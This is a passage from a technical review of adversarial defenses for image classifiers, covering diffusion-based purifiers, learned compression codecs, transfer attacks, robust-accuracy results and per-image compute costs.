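Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, mapped what purifiers do to individual colour values. They randomly raised or lowered every value in an image by 16/255, repeated this five times, and compared the average of ten purifier outputs with the average for the unaltered image. They sorted the values into three groups:

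- *Purified* values never changed by more than 2/255.
- *Smoothed* values always changed by more than that in the same direction, whichever way the noise had pushed the input.
- *Sensitive* values still depended on the noise, so an attacker could use them.

Stronger purifiers had more purified and smoothed values and fewer sensitive ones. Even a purified value may differ from the original image, because it is compared with the purifier's output for that image. This agrees with Liu and Wei's account, in which a purifier can suppress the effect of a perturbation without restoring the original.

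Some of the smoothed values may be due to chance. Liu and Wei's measurements on CIFAR-10 imply that an average of ten purifications still varies by about five colour levels, more than the threshold of two. All five comparisons also share one baseline. If random variation dominated, all five differences would point the same way a third of the time, because the baseline would be the highest or lowest of the six averages that often.

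Wang and colleagues also found that the sensitive regions of different purifiers overlap, and built an attack that exploits this overlap. It runs PGD with 40 steps and five random draws against a low-compute diffusion purifier with three denoising steps. The attacker then sends the resulting images, unchanged, to eight other purifiers in front of the same ResNet-50. The eight include a simple blur, JPEG, DiffPure and newer diffusion methods.

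At 4/255, the attack succeeded on an average of 80.4% of ImageNet-type images that every system had classified correctly beforehand. The attacker knew the classifier but not the purifier, so keeping the purifier secret offers little protection. Testers can also use the attack as a check that takes little compute and avoids the memory problem.

### Learned compression and realistic detail

A learned image codec also rebuilds its input. One network, the encoder, turns the picture into a short code, and another, the decoder, reconstructs a picture from it. Räber, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *Keep It Real*, tested such codecs as a defense and found that the ones that produce more realistic pictures are harder to attack. Codecs of this kind learn by minimising

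$$L=L_{\text{rate}}+\lambda D-\beta R .$$

$L_{\text{rate}}$ is the length of the code, $D$ is the reconstruction's difference from the original picture, and $R$ measures realism, or how closely the reconstructions as a group resemble natural images. The weights $\lambda$ and $\beta$ set the balance among these terms. When compressing a picture of a tree, a codec with high realism invents plausible leaves instead of blurring them, as a codec with low realism tends to do.

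Räber and colleagues attacked each codec and classifier together. They ran PGD with the codec's real gradients. They also ran two versions of BPDA, one that treated the codec as if it did nothing and one that used a network trained to imitate it. Other attacks tried to make the codec distort the image as much as possible, or computed gradients at a different realism setting from the one in use. The table gives ResNet-50 accuracy on ImageNet under the most effective attack for each type of codec, except for MRIC, which they attacked only with PGD.

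| Codec | Realism | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperprior | Low | 0.98% | 0.02% | 0.00% |
| HiFiC | High | 11.83% | 6.65% | 1.80% |
| MRIC | Low | 26.68% | 12.20% | 2.90% |
| MRIC | High | 39.00% | 21.10% | 6.40% |
| CRDR | Low | 16.30% | 8.60% | 4.10% |
| CRDR | High | 34.50% | 21.18% | 7.98% |

MRIC and CRDR allow the cleanest comparison of low and high realism because a single network can run at either setting. Accuracy with standard JPEG was 5.19% at a perturbation size of 4/255 and 0.24% at 8/255. With a vision transformer in place of the ResNet, CRDR's accuracy at 4/255 was 14.44% with low realism and 28.28% with high realism.

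Räber and colleagues conclude that gradient masking does not explain the difference. These codecs are deterministic, so randomness does not hide the gradient. But the attacks used only ten PGD steps by default, and attacking a decoder that generates new detail may take many more. Until accuracy stops falling as the number of steps rises, the results show that realistic codecs are harder to attack but do not establish that fewer adversarial examples exist.

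Liu and Wei's results also raise doubts about whether realism explains robustness. Across diffusion purifiers, they found no consistent relation between robustness and how closely the purified images as a group resembled clean ones. The compression rate predicted robustness much better. Measuring that rate in the same codec at low and high realism would help show whether realism itself affects robustness or only accompanies stronger shrinking.

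### Is the remaining robustness real?

Several tests support the claim that DiffPure keeps some robustness. Separate groups using full or exact gradients measured 43–47% accuracy under attack with one purification. Accuracy was still about 42% when 50 purifications were averaged, which removes most of the defense's randomness, so that the attack and the defense use nearly the same function. Liu and Wei found 23.7% even when the attacker knew every random draw, and compression accounts for most of that.

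However, better attacks have lowered the figure by nearly 30 points since 2022, and the energy-based purifier lost almost all of its robust accuracy. Twenty draws and 100 steps may still be too few. Sitawarin and colleagues needed more than a thousand steps before accuracy levelled off against their random transformations, while Du and colleagues' evidence that the loss settles within 20 steps comes from one example image. If Liu and Wei's account is right, an attack closer to the best direction would lower accuracy further, and they suggest that EOT with many more draws is one way to find that direction. They also cite a 2024 study that measured 16.8% with the randomness controlled.

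Some of DiffPure's robustness is probably real, because shrinking a perturbation makes a classifier harder to fool. But the 42% is only an upper bound, and it is more than 30 points below the 73.71% that adversarial training alone has reached at the same budget.

### The cost per image

DiffPure makes classification very slow. On an NVIDIA V100 graphics processor, Nie and colleagues measured these times for a single image:

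| Dataset | Classifier alone | With DiffPure | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, $t^*=0.1$ | 0.055 s | 10.56 s | about 190 times |
| ImageNet, $t^*=0.15$ | 0.062 s | 17.14 s | about 276 times |

Purification time grows in proportion to $t^*$, so the extra noise that improves robustness also takes longer to remove. Running 50 purifications one after another and averaging them would take nearly nine minutes per CIFAR-10 image. An adversarially trained classifier takes no longer to classify an image than an ordinary one with the same architecture.

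Newer hardware and shorter denoising processes make purification faster. *NADD* (Nguyen, Ta and colleagues, 2026) reports times for several purifiers on ImageNet with an H100 processor. DiffPure took 4.13 seconds, and a method that adds noise over several runs took up to 46.98 seconds. The paper's own purifier took 1.08 seconds. It uses more noise than DiffPure but fewer than 38 denoising steps, and it corrects the image during denoising to keep the result within a chosen range of distances from the input.

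Nguyen and colleagues report 44.23% accuracy under AutoAttack at a perturbation budget of 4/255. Adversarial training had already reached 59.56% at that budget, so their claim of a record for both purification and adversarial training is wrong about adversarial training.

A deterministic denoiser can reduce the number of steps much further. *ADBM* tested one on CIFAR-10 and reported 93.50% clean and 41.21% robust accuracy with 100 steps, and 91.80% and 41.41% with one step. At DiffPure's speed on a V100, one step would take about a tenth of a second, bringing the total time to about three times the plain classifier's. The random denoiser needs many steps, and its clean accuracy fell from 90.49% to 68.75% when it used only five.

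Testing the defense takes far longer than using it. Du and colleagues needed about 18 minutes per image on their hardware for the exact-gradient attack, 23 for the adjoint method and four for the shortened substitute. One full experiment on 510 images took nine days, which helps explain why published tests use so few images and attack steps.
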